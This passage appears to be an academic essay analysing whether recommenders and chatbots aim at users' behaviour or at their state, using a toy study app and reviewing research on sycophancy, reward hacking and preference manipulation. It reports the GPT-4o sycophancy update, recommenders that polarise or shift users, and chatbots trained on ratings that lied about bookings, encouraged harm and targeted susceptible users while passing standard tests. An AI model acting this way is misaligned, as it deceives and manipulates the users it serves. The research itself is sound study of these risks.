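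The observer must also decide how long to wait for the system to adapt. Kenton and colleagues measure a system's policy after its learning has settled. An app retrained once a year adapts to its learners over several years, but in any one month it behaves like an app that is never retrained.

The result also depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues consider the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the diagram, their method identifies the blueprint as a decision and correctness as its utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out correctness instead makes it the utility. Similarly, an observer who recorded the study app's replies and its learners' moods, but not their messages, would conclude that the message app's goal was to unsettle people.

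Abel and colleagues cite this dependence on variables to support their view that agency is relative to a frame. The method can also merge agents that most people would consider separate. When a human and a robot share a utility, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is a mistake. It could likewise treat a study app that scored understanding and a learner who wanted to understand as one agent.

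Splitting a system into parts causes the opposite problem. Kenton and colleagues analyse actor-critic systems, in which a critic learns to predict rewards and an actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Using their method, they identify two agents, one aiming at accurate predictions and the other at high ratings. Neither aims at the reward, although the system as a whole seems to pursue it. The study app has much the same structure. Its predictor learns to forecast messages, and its selection step picks the reply with the highest forecast. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a simpler diagram with a single agent is also accurate, but they don't show why.

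*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) supplies the missing argument by proving that a causal model with one reward-maximising agent faithfully represents the one-step actor-critic system. Faithful representation requires the simpler model to give the same results as the more detailed one under matching interventions. The proof supports the claim that the retrained study app aims at messages, even though neither of its parts does. But it assumes idealised parts, so it does not cover an app like the one that settled on explanations because it never tried reassurance.

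Jørgensen and colleagues also limit what an observer can achieve by redrawing a system's boundaries. They note that anything is an agent if its utility can be constant, because every choice is then equally good. They call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in response to something else in the model. They prove that if none of the parts behind a choice responds to changes elsewhere, no faithful simpler model that keeps all the information the choice depends on can turn those parts into a non-trivial agent. Regrouping the parts of an app that looks up its replies in a fixed table therefore won't make it a non-trivial agent. The observer would have to include something that adapts, such as the staff who update the table.

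Whether a larger group counts as one agent is then partly an empirical question. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on pollution levels. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with assuming that nothing had changed, this method reduced the prediction error by 89% when countries followed the median vote, but increased it by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. By the same standard, a company, its engineers and its feed are one agent to the extent that treating them as one predicts how the feed will change when its users change.

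## Objectives about what users do and objectives about the state they are in

People who agree that the retrained study app has a goal can still disagree about whether that goal is to get messages or to keep learners unsettled. Both goals fit its replies to the original learners. A reply that settles these learners with probability s gets another message with probability 0.9 − 0.5s, so the replies least likely to settle them are also the most likely to get another message.

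More data of the same kind would not help distinguish the two goals. Suppose settled learners write again with probability a and unsettled learners with probability b. If s is the probability that a learner is settled, the chance of another message is b − (b − a)s, which falls as s rises whenever b is greater than a. The same replies would still serve both goals best, even across a million learners who varied in how much they wrote, as long as unsettled learners wrote more and replies affected messages only through mood.

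### Means and ends

The adaptation test distinguished the two goals by reversing learners' writing habits. The retrained message app switched to reassurance because the chance of another message became 0.4 + 0.5s. The app that scored unsettled learners kept teasing.

That difference clarifies the old distinction between final and instrumental goals. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. Unsettling learners was an instrumental goal for the message app, so the app stopped doing it once that no longer brought in messages.

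A system could also have both goals as final goals. Suppose its score is the chance of another message plus w times the chance that the learner is unsettled. After the habits change, the score is

0.4 + 0.5s + w(1 − s) = 0.4 + w + (0.5 − w)s,

which favours reassurance whenever w is less than 0.5. An app that switches might therefore still give unsettledness up to half as much weight as messages. The switch limits how much the app cares about unsettling people for its own sake, but it doesn't show that the amount is zero.

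Adding a reply to the menu can give a tighter limit on w without any change in the learners. Suppose the app can ask the learner a direct question, which leaves 70% of learners settled but gets an answer 85% of the time because people tend to answer questions. An app that scores replies only by whether they get a message will ask the question, since the tease gets a message only 80% of the time. With the mixed score, the question scores 0.85 + 0.3w and the tease scores 0.80 + 0.8w, so the app asks the question only if w is less than 0.1. This test works even on a frozen app, if its predictor makes good estimates for a kind of reply that is new to it.

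### The case against relying on behaviour

If an app that scores messages unsettles people as a side effect, an obvious remedy is to score their state instead. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) made an early case for looking beyond what users do. They complained that developers of recommender systems preferred clicks and purchases to ratings, tested new versions by comparing users' activity, and ignored what users said they wanted when it conflicted with what they did.

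One example comes from a 2014 conference talk by Neil Hunt about Netflix. The company's main measure was whether people watched films, which doesn't show whether they get value from the service or are addicted to it.

Ekstrand and Willemsen describe two reasons people might say one thing and do another. They may not know what they really want, in which case their behaviour is the better guide. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on past behaviour will reinforce the habit. Someone who says they want to eat better but keeps ordering pizza could fit either description. The order history would be the same in both cases, so a recommender that uses only that history can't distinguish them.

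They want developers to keep behavioural data, and they cite an experienced practitioner, Xavier Amatriain, who says it works better than explicit ratings "almost always". They are interested in the exceptions, such as saving energy, acquiring new musical tastes, or making a social media feed less stressful. For most of these they offer an argument and a research agenda instead of test results. The argument is still enough to show that predicting behaviour perfectly would not establish that a recommender is helping.

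*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a similar worry mathematically. Users in the model have two conflicting sets of preferences, one impulsive and one forward-looking. The platform aims to make users better off but sees only how much they engage, so the problem does not depend on the company being greedy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. After each video, impulse makes the user watch another with some fixed probability. On feed A that probability is 0.5, so the user watches 2 videos on average, each worth 1 unit to the user on reflection. On feed B it is 0.9, so the user watches 10 on average. The first is worth 2 units, but each of the others wastes a little time and is worth −0.1. Feed B therefore gives the user 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 units in total, compared with 2 for feed A. Opening feed B is still better than not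 opening it, so the user keeps coming back, and feed B gets five times as much viewing. If the platform treats viewing as evidence of benefit, it will choose feed B, even if the company sincerely wants to help the user. Someone who inferred the software's goal from that intention would wrongly predict feed A.

### Scoring a state that nobody observes

An objective about users' state relies on an estimate of that state, which has to come from their behaviour, other people's labels or what users say about themselves. The system may then choose outputs that raise the estimate whether or not they improve the state.

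Suppose the study app asks each learner "Feeling better?" and scores replies by the predicted chance of a yes. Settled learners say yes 95% of the time and unsettled learners 40% of the time. Reassurance settles 70% of learners, so the chance of a yes is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785.

Now give the app a fourth reply, which praises the learner warmly. It settles only half of them, but the others feel rude saying no to someone so nice, so 80% of them say yes. The chance of a yes after praise is

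0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.875.

The app will praise everyone. Its reported results will improve while the share of learners who are actually settled falls from 70% to 50%.

This app could plausibly still be aiming at settled learners, with a mistaken belief that a yes means success, only if some evidence could correct that belief. Suppose the operators also interview a sample of learners and find that praise settles only half of them. An app that treats both the button and the interviews as evidence about mood, and gives the interviews more weight, will go back to reassurance. If the app's score is simply the predicted chance of a yes, the interviews make no difference to it. The operators may rewrite the score after reading them, but that correction comes from the operators' goal, not the app's.

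Labels have similar problems. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, describe a companion chatbot trained with a reward for empathy. They worried that human annotators would judge replies by their own preferences, since a remark that one person finds warm may seem intrusive to another. They therefore had a language model infer each user's personality and preferences and grade replies from that point of view. The annotator who had labelled the conversation then checked the results, but was not necessarily the user whose feelings were being judged.

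The same team found that a second reward, for sounding human, was easy to exploit. When they trained its judge on isolated remarks, the resulting replies sounded human but did not fit the conversation. So they trained the judge on remarks in context, including conversations in which they had replaced the last user message with one from another dialogue.

### PUMA's belief about its client

PUMA, the counselling system by Luo and colleagues, has the most explicit model of a user's state among the systems discussed here. It uses motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people resolve their doubts about changing a habit. It tracks which of three stages the client has reached: precontemplation (not seeing a problem), contemplation (seeing one but having no plan) or preparation (having a concrete next step). The stages come from the Transtheoretical Model, a psychological theory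 of behaviour change that Ekstrand and Willemsen had recommended to designers of recommender systems a decade earlier.

PUMA keeps a probability distribution over the client's possible states, called its belief. Its world model has two parts. One predicts how each counselling move, such as an open question or a piece of information, will change the client's state, and the other predicts what a client in a given state will say. After each client message, PUMA updates its belief by combining the state it predicted with the evidence in the client's words, then revises the world model if the message was surprising.

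To choose its next move, PUMA minimises a quantity called expected free energy. The idea comes from the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as ways of reducing surprise. Luo and colleagues write it as

G(a) = E[ H(q(s′ | o′, a)) ] + E[ −log p_pref(o′) ].

Here a is a possible move, o′ is the client's next message, and s′ is the client's next state. The belief about that state after the message is q, and H is its entropy. The distribution p_pref gives high probability to the system's preferred messages. The first term is the expected remaining uncertainty about the client's state, and the second is a penalty for less preferred messages. PUMA chooses the move with the lowest total.

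The preference in this formula concerns what the client says, not how ready the client is to change. A client who announces a plan just to end the session would satisfy it as well as one who means it. The published selection prompt instead tells a language model to consider what it still needs to learn about the patient, and which move would "best advance the patient toward change". A reader would attribute a behaviour-level objective to PUMA from the formula alone, but a state-level one from the prompt alone.

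The first term can also create an objective that nobody intended. Luo and colleagues derive the term from how much the system would learn from the client's response, measured as the uncertainty before the response minus the uncertainty after it. They drop the uncertainty before the response, arguing that it hardly varies from move to move. In the study app, it varies enough to matter, as these values in bits show.

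| Reply | Uncertainty about mood before the learner responds | Expected uncertainty afterwards | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Explain | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Tease | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.15 |

The explanation scores best on the full measure because the app learns the most from what happens next. The tease scores best on the shortened measure, even though the app learns the least from it, because it unsettles people so reliably that little doubt remains. A system that minimised the shortened term would have a reason to make its users predictable, which is a goal about their state that is not among its stated preferences. Counselling moves may differ less in this respect than the study app's replies, and the simplification would then be harmless.

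Luo and colleagues measured success by "stage lift", the average number of stages that clients advanced. All the clients in this test started at the first stage, so the maximum was 2. The table gives the results for the version built on Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, and for DIIR, the strongest rival system in the comparison.

| System | Stage lift | Clients who reached preparation |
|---|---|---|
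| Full PUMA | 1.62 | 75.9% |
| Selection without the world model's predictions | 1.45 | 62.1% |
| No selection by expected free energy | 1.41 | 62.1% |
| No inference of the client's prior state | 1.41 | 62.1% |
| Neither world model nor this selection step | 1.35 | 55.2% |
| DIIR | 1.07 | 52.0% |

The full PUMA system beat DIIR by 0.55, and PUMA without its world model and selection step still beat it by 0.28. So about half of the advantage came from something other than choosing moves by their predicted effects. The differences also rest on few cases. PUMA's percentages fit a group of 29 clients. If that was the group's size, the full system got 22 of them to the last stage, and each version with one part removed got 18.

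These clients were simulated. A language model wrote their messages, and a program tracked their stage. The program moved a client out of the first stage once the counsellor's remarks were close enough in meaning to 30% of the sentences on a list from the client's profile, which included the client's beliefs and motivations. It moved the client into the last stage when a readiness number passed a threshold, and this number rose mainly when the counsellor touched on items from the list. A client's "state" was therefore largely a tally of what the counsellor had said. A counsellor could raise it by guessing which topics were on the list, whether or not the same remarks would persuade a real person.

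Luo and colleagues say they use the simulator to compare systems and don't treat the results as evidence of clinical effectiveness. They also tested PUMA's estimates against labelled counselling sessions, where it identified the client's current stage in 69% of turns and predicted the next one in 72%. On a second set of real transcripts, with different labels, the figures were 64% and 53%. A selection step that relied on these estimates would often choose outputs meant to move the client from a stage they weren't in.

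### Real reactions and predicted feelings

Two systems from 2026 use predictions about users as rewards in training. One starts from what real users wrote, and the other starts from how simulated users are supposed to feel.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model, a program that scores replies so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones. Their data came from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Another language model read the user's next message after each reply and sorted it into categories. After dropping the unclear cases, the team had about 186,000 examples at four levels: rejecting the reply, correcting an error, engaging positively and expressing satisfaction. The reward model predicts the level y for a new reply x, and its score is the expected value,

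R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

For example, if the four levels have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.8.

Peng and colleagues call these levels of satisfaction, which is a user state, but the evidence for them is limited. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. To find more positive examples, the team counted a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction. In the study app, a tease that drew a curious question would be rated at the second-highest level, but a reassurance that let the learner close the app and go to bed would get no rating, because there would be no next message to classify.

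Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, even if the refusal is right. The team found 572 complaints of this kind and corrected their labels. Without this correction, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal in one safety test fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, but its accuracy on harmless requests that deserved a helpful answer rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. A few hundred judgments by the developers therefore had a large effect on which responses the reward model scored highly, so its score is not simply a forecast of how users will react.

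User reactions can also be more informative than the flattery example suggests. One difficult benchmark tests whether a reward model can choose the correct answer when a wrong one has a more appealing style. The larger version of WildReward scored 69.7% on it, while the best conventional reward model in the comparison scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because people complain about long, wrong answers.

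In *EmoLLM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a chatbot in role-play conversations with simulated users and reward it for how much the user's predicted emotional state improves from the start of the conversation to the end. This is nominally a state-level objective. The reward would give no credit to a reply that kept the user writing but left them feeling worse.

The training also includes a reward for predicting the user's state, which is easy to confuse with the emotional reward. After each reply, the model takes the user's role and predicts how the user's needs, view of the situation and emotions will change. A second language model then scores the prediction for plausibility and for whether it fits the conversation and the chatbot's strategy. An accurate forecast that a blunt remark will hurt someone could score well, because only the emotional reward explicitly favours making users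 feel better.

EmoLLM reached a satisfactory resolution in 92.1% of a set of emotional conversations, compared with 88.7% for the model it was built from. Users' final emotional state averaged 4.86 out of 5 with EmoLLM and 4.58 with the original model. Without the plausibility reward, EmoLLM's figures fell to 87.2% and 4.61. None of the reported ablations removes only the emotional reward, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding better feelings.

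The users' feelings existed only as scores. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini played the users and judged the replies during training, and language models filled both roles again in the evaluation. In a small blinded check, people ranked 100 sets of conversations, and EmoLLM's ranked highest. This is some evidence that the conversations were good, but these people were judging transcripts, and the chatbot had not comforted them.

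Knowing what would change each system's training helps to show what the system aims at. If real people began to show dissatisfaction in a new way, new conversations could change WildReward's labels and then the chatbots trained with it. EmoLLM's training would stay the same unless someone updated the simulated users or the judge. By the adaptation test, the process that produces EmoLLM aims at the judge's ratings of a simulated person, and it serves real feelings only as far as the simulation and the judge represent them accurately. WildReward draws more directly on real people, but it relies on their messages, which may be weak evidence of how they feel.

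Once trained, EmoLLM replies without predicting the user's reaction. If it has a goal about how users feel, that goal comes from its training, in the way Butlin's account describes, rather than from comparing predicted feelings before each reply.

### The GPT-4o update

Giving user ratings more influence over training can make a model sycophantic, as happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

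OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable replies.

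This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not claim that the ratings were the only cause. The update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company noted that memory of past conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases. It also said the ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

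OpenAI used a thumbs-up, which is something a user does, as evidence that the reply had helped. Its tests before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. In a small trial that measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, users seemed to like the new model. If people reward flattery, it will register as an improvement in such a trial, just as praise did with the study app's yes button. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

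It would be a stretch to say the model had a final goal of flattering people. Training made highly rewarded replies more likely, and flattery seems to have been one way to earn the reward. Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI first tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the instructions the model receives at the start of every conversation. If that worked, as OpenAI implies without giving figures, at least some of the flattery was a habit that a few sentences could override. The training process is a better candidate for having a goal, and the ratings had become part of what it optimized for.

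OpenAI said in its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is presumably closer to what the company wants, but it is also a user state, so OpenAI would have to estimate it from what users later do or say. The easiest thing to measure is whether they keep coming back, and people can keep coming back to a chatbot for the same two reasons they keep watching films.

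## Whether looking ahead at later user responses makes the difference

After the sycophantic update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which means counting user responses beyond the next one. Some people think counting later responses is what gives a system a goal. In their view, a system that sends the output with the best predicted immediate response is only ranking outputs, and it has a goal when it accepts a worse response now to get better ones later. Butlin's exclusion of most bandit systems is one version of this view. Others think choosing an output for its predicted result is already directed at that result, however soon it comes.

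The study app can show the difference if it gains a fourth reply, flattery. An unsettled learner answers flattery with probability 0.60 and is then certain to write at the next turn. A tease gets a message with probability 0.80 and leaves the learner settled with probability 0.2. At the next turn, the best available reply gets a message from a settled learner with probability 0.60 and from an unsettled one with probability 0.80. The chance of a message at the turn after a tease is therefore

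0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.76.

| First reply | Message now | Message next turn | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure | 0.55 | 0.66 | 1.21 |
| Explain | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.35 |
| Tease | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.56 |
| Flatter | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

An app that counts expected messages over two turns instead of one will flatter the user rather than tease, because flattery yields 0.20 fewer expected messages on the first turn but 0.24 more on the second. If the app gave second-turn messages less than about 83% of the weight of first-turn messages, it would tease instead.

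These totals assume that the app gets its second turn even if the learner ignores the first reply, perhaps by sending a reminder. If silence ended the session, flattery would get only 0.60 + 0.60 × 1.00 = 1.20 messages. The tease would get about 1.4, so the two-turn app would tease too. Two apps with different horizons can therefore behave identically when giving up messages now would not increase the total.

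### Is one-turn selection only ranking?

The two-turn app also ranks its replies. Its engineers could train a predictor to forecast total messages over two turns, and the selection step would then sort 1.60 and 1.56 just as the one-turn app sorts 0.60 and 0.80. The two apps differ in what their predictors forecast. Q-learning systems work much like the two-turn app, choosing the action with the highest estimate of total future reward. If sorting predictions can't amount to having a goal, these systems don't have goals either.

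The length of a turn is also somewhat arbitrary. An app that makes a single choice to maximise this month's messages plans only one step, but it looks further into the future than an app that plans two messages ahead. And the one-turn app already uses means to an end, because it unsettles learners so that they send another message.

A defender of the stricter view can reply that only the two-turn app needs information about how its replies change the situations it will face later. This is a real difference in what the two systems must learn, and it also makes the two-turn app's goal easier to detect. If the app flatters learners and its predictions are accurate, an observer can rule out getting the next message as its goal. The observer can then check whether the app switches to teasing on the last turn of a session, when there are no later messages to gain.

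This suggests that how far ahead a system looks is part of what its goal is, and that it can have a goal without looking past the user's next response. A system that aims to get the next message would, in some situations, reply differently from one that aims to get the most messages over two turns.

### How a longer horizon affects influence

Researchers have also disagreed about whether a short horizon keeps a system from having a reason to influence its users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that no horizon guarantees that a system will have no such reason. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives influence more time to produce benefits, but it can also include downsides that a short horizon leaves out.

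One of the paper's examples is a recommender that can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first attempt, which earns a reward of −100, but it changes his views, so each later attempt earns +100. The total reward is 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so influencing Bob becomes worthwhile from the third step. The paper proves a more general result for simple cases in which a user can change once and never change back. If the system can get a higher average reward after the change than without it, changing the user is always the best policy over a long enough horizon.

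Clickbait, by contrast, gets a strong response now but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A recommender that looks one step ahead will choose it every time, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it. According to the same paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) added reinforcement learning to a simulated health adviser for a similar reason, because a short-horizon analysis had missed how the advice affected workers' trust over time.

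A system can also accept a worse immediate response without changing anyone's preferences. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which users leave after a recommendation they dislike. Half the users like category 1 with probability 0.95 and category 2 with probability 0.79. For the other half, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.81. The recommender can't tell the two groups apart at the start, so a first recommendation from category 2 has a better chance of being liked than one from category 1, 0.80 against 0.525.

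A user who likes each recommendation with probability p accepts p/(1 − p) of them on average before leaving. Always recommending category 1 therefore gets

0.5 × 0.95/0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10/0.90 = 9.55

successful recommendations per user, while category 2 gets only about 4.0. The better long-run policy loses most of the second group immediately and keeps the first group for a long time. An observer who saw only the growing enthusiasm of the remaining users might think that the recommender had changed their tastes.

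### Incentives that come from training

Training can favour influence on users that a system's score does not include. The study app's operators might run 20 copies of it, each scoring replies only by the chance of the next message. If one copy's faulty predictor put that chance at 0.85 for flattery, the copy would flatter everyone. Over many two-turn sessions, it would average 1.60 messages per session, while the accurate copies would average 1.56. If the operators regularly replaced the least successful copies with duplicates of the most successful, the faulty predictor would spread. Eventually the apps would choose replies that get fewer messages immediately but more later, although each would still score only the next message. Retraining each predictor on its own logs would counteract this by correcting the error.

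Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this process experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's incoming data caused by its own outputs. The incentive to cause such a change is hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know whether changing the training method, but not the performance measure, could reveal the incentive.

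In one test, a program predicted two random numbers, each zero on average. Predicting zero for both gave the smallest expected error in the current round, but predicting above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict in the next round. In another test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lost the agent half a point in the current round and gained it one point in the next. Always cooperating averaged 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. The training algorithm counted only the current round, so the researchers expected agents to learn to defect.

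Ordinary training produced the expected short-sighted behaviour in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed current performance for later performance.

The outer process's longer horizon explained only part of the effect, which appeared even when replacements happened after every round. A standard form of Q-learning with no population, set to ignore all future rewards, also kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because agents tend to repeat their actions, much of this one's experience with each action came just after it had taken that same action. This made cooperation look better for the current round than it was. Setting a system's horizon to one step therefore doesn't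 guarantee that it will act as if only one step counts.

The researchers also built the news simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later adapted, in which recommendations change both what users like and how often they return. Across 20 trials, the recommender became accurate sooner with population-based training, and users' interests drifted faster and further. At accuracies above 60%, this method also caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. The drift was built into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that a training method can increase it.

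Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner would benefit from each sacrifice. This mostly worked in the two small tests but not in the news simulation.

The mix of users who return also changes in that simulation, which is easy to overlook because no individual has to change. Suppose the study app teases 100 learners. Half enjoy puzzles, answer 95% of teases and return each week with probability 0.9. The other half answer 65% and return with probability 0.5. At first, learners answer 80% of teases overall. After three weeks, about 36 puzzle lovers and 6 others remain, and they answer 91%. A predictor fitted to the new logs will give teasing a higher score than before, even though the app has lost more than half its learners and gets fewer messages in total.

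### Simulated recommenders that plan ahead

Krueger and colleagues studied planning that training had introduced by accident. In two later simulations, researchers gave recommenders long horizons on purpose.

In a 2021 version of *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023), Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system to make 30 political recommendations to each of five simulated users, who ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. For each recommendation, the system chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and it earned one point per click. Seeing content from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on content from their own side, an effect loosely based on research into polarisation on social media.

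The system learned a strategy with three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it inferred a user's leanings from their clicks. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended the opposing side, although few users clicked. In the remaining half, it recommended the user's own side, which now got more clicks. It also used this strategy on partisan users who were not in its training, but not on the centrist, who could not be polarised in the simulation.

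How far ahead a recommender looks can determine whether it shows right-wing articles to the strongly left-wing user. This user clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and right-wing ones with probability 0.1, so showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses an expected 0.3 clicks. Suppose, as an illustration, that each right-wing article shown multiplied the chance of a left-wing click by 1.1. The first would raise that chance from 0.40 to 0.44, and the lost clicks would be made up after eight left-wing articles. A recommender with 30 articles to show can make up the loss, but one that looks only five articles ahead can't.

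Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the polarising strategy with a simpler policy that recommended ten articles at random and then kept to the most successful source. The simpler policy earned similar rewards, but repeated training runs kept producing the polarising strategy. A recommender may therefore learn to change its users for a small gain, even when its operators would lose little by forbidding this.

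In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared horizons more directly by training one recommender for immediate engagement and another, by reinforcement learning, for long-run engagement. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that were convenient given the content they expected to see. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The researchers judged the items users chose by three standards: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed from random recommendations.

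| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, all three standards | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, all three standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Looking ahead increased engagement by 31%, but the content users ended up with had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-horizon recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. The horizon alone probably doesn't explain this result, because in the last row, where the objective included all three standards, the recommender that planned ahead served users' initial preferences better than any of the others. Planning made each system better at achieving what its objective rewarded, including stable preferences when the objective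 rewarded them.

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a system could do better by shifting users' preferences, and they note that this won't be true everywhere. The results are good evidence that a planner will use such an opportunity, but they don't show how often one arises with real users.

### Training chatbots on users' ratings

Language models can learn to exploit users even when they are trained with almost no lookahead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model for its time, to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered therapy, booking a trip, advice about a risky action, and political questions.

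Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence. When its booking tool failed, the booking assistant told users that their trip was booked. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful after this kind of training.

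The therapy conversations had only one turn, so the chatbot did not have to plan. It didn't have to change its users either, since they already wanted approval. But in the advice conversations, the user was undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking, chose whether to do it, and later gave a rating. In this simulation, users who did it had a good experience and gave higher ratings, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Its first message was useful partly because of what it led the user to do next, like flattery in the two-turn study app. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

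Another experiment tested whether the chatbot would single out susceptible users. Some therapy users would reward harmful encouragement and others would not, and the two groups had different background traits. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in that group and behaved appropriately with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An observer could easily conclude from a typical conversation that this chatbot aimed to give good advice.

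Asking the model for its reasons would not have helped much in identifying its goal. When Williams and colleagues let it reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Training had rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so the user's good is unlikely to have been the model's goal.

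The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two. But training was unstable at the longer horizons, and they concluded that their method was too weak to optimise over them. It is therefore still unknown whether longer horizons would increase harm with a better method.

More recently, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found similar problems when models compete for an audience, again in simulation. Optimising models for success raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These harms increased even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. None of these results comes from comparing a short horizon with a long one, so they support the case against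 optimising for audience approval more than any view about planning.

*Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimised for people's well-being, attributes more of the problem to short horizons. It says that affirming a user's beliefs scores well in short-term evaluations even when it harms the user over time. That is plausible, but a longer horizon would help only if the harm eventually lowered the score, and a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot may keep rating it highly for years.

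### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) restate the computer scientist Stuart Russell's influential claim about where such incentives lead, which is that a recommender can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable. They say that simulations have shown this and cite the work of Kasirzadeh and Evans as an example.

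That simulation measured clicks, not how predictable users are. A user whose chance of clicking rises from 0.4 to 0.6 clicks more often but is just as hard to predict, with an uncertainty of 0.97 bits at both levels. The user becomes more predictable than at the start only when that chance exceeds 0.6. At 0.75, the highest chance the simulation allowed, the uncertainty is 0.81 bits.

The aim of making accurate forecasts can conflict with the aim of getting messages. If the study app had a reply so dull that only 5% of learners answered it, a forecast of silence would be right 95% of the time. A forecast that learners would answer a tease would be right only 80% of the time. An app that chose replies to make its forecasts accurate would therefore send the dull one, even though the tease would get more messages. In the usual design, the predictor is trained for accuracy but doesn't choose what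 to send, so nothing directly rewards the system for making learners predictable.

Carroll and colleagues' simulation is closer to Russell's claim, because its planner moved users towards preferences that made their choices less random. But the researchers had built those preferences into the simulation to demonstrate the incentive, and the planner was rewarded for engagement. Krueger and colleagues' news recommender is the closest match. It was judged on the accuracy of its predictions, which also determined which article users saw. As it became more accurate, its audience usually narrowed to a single type of user. But some of the extra accuracy may have come from better learning rather than from users who were easier to predict.

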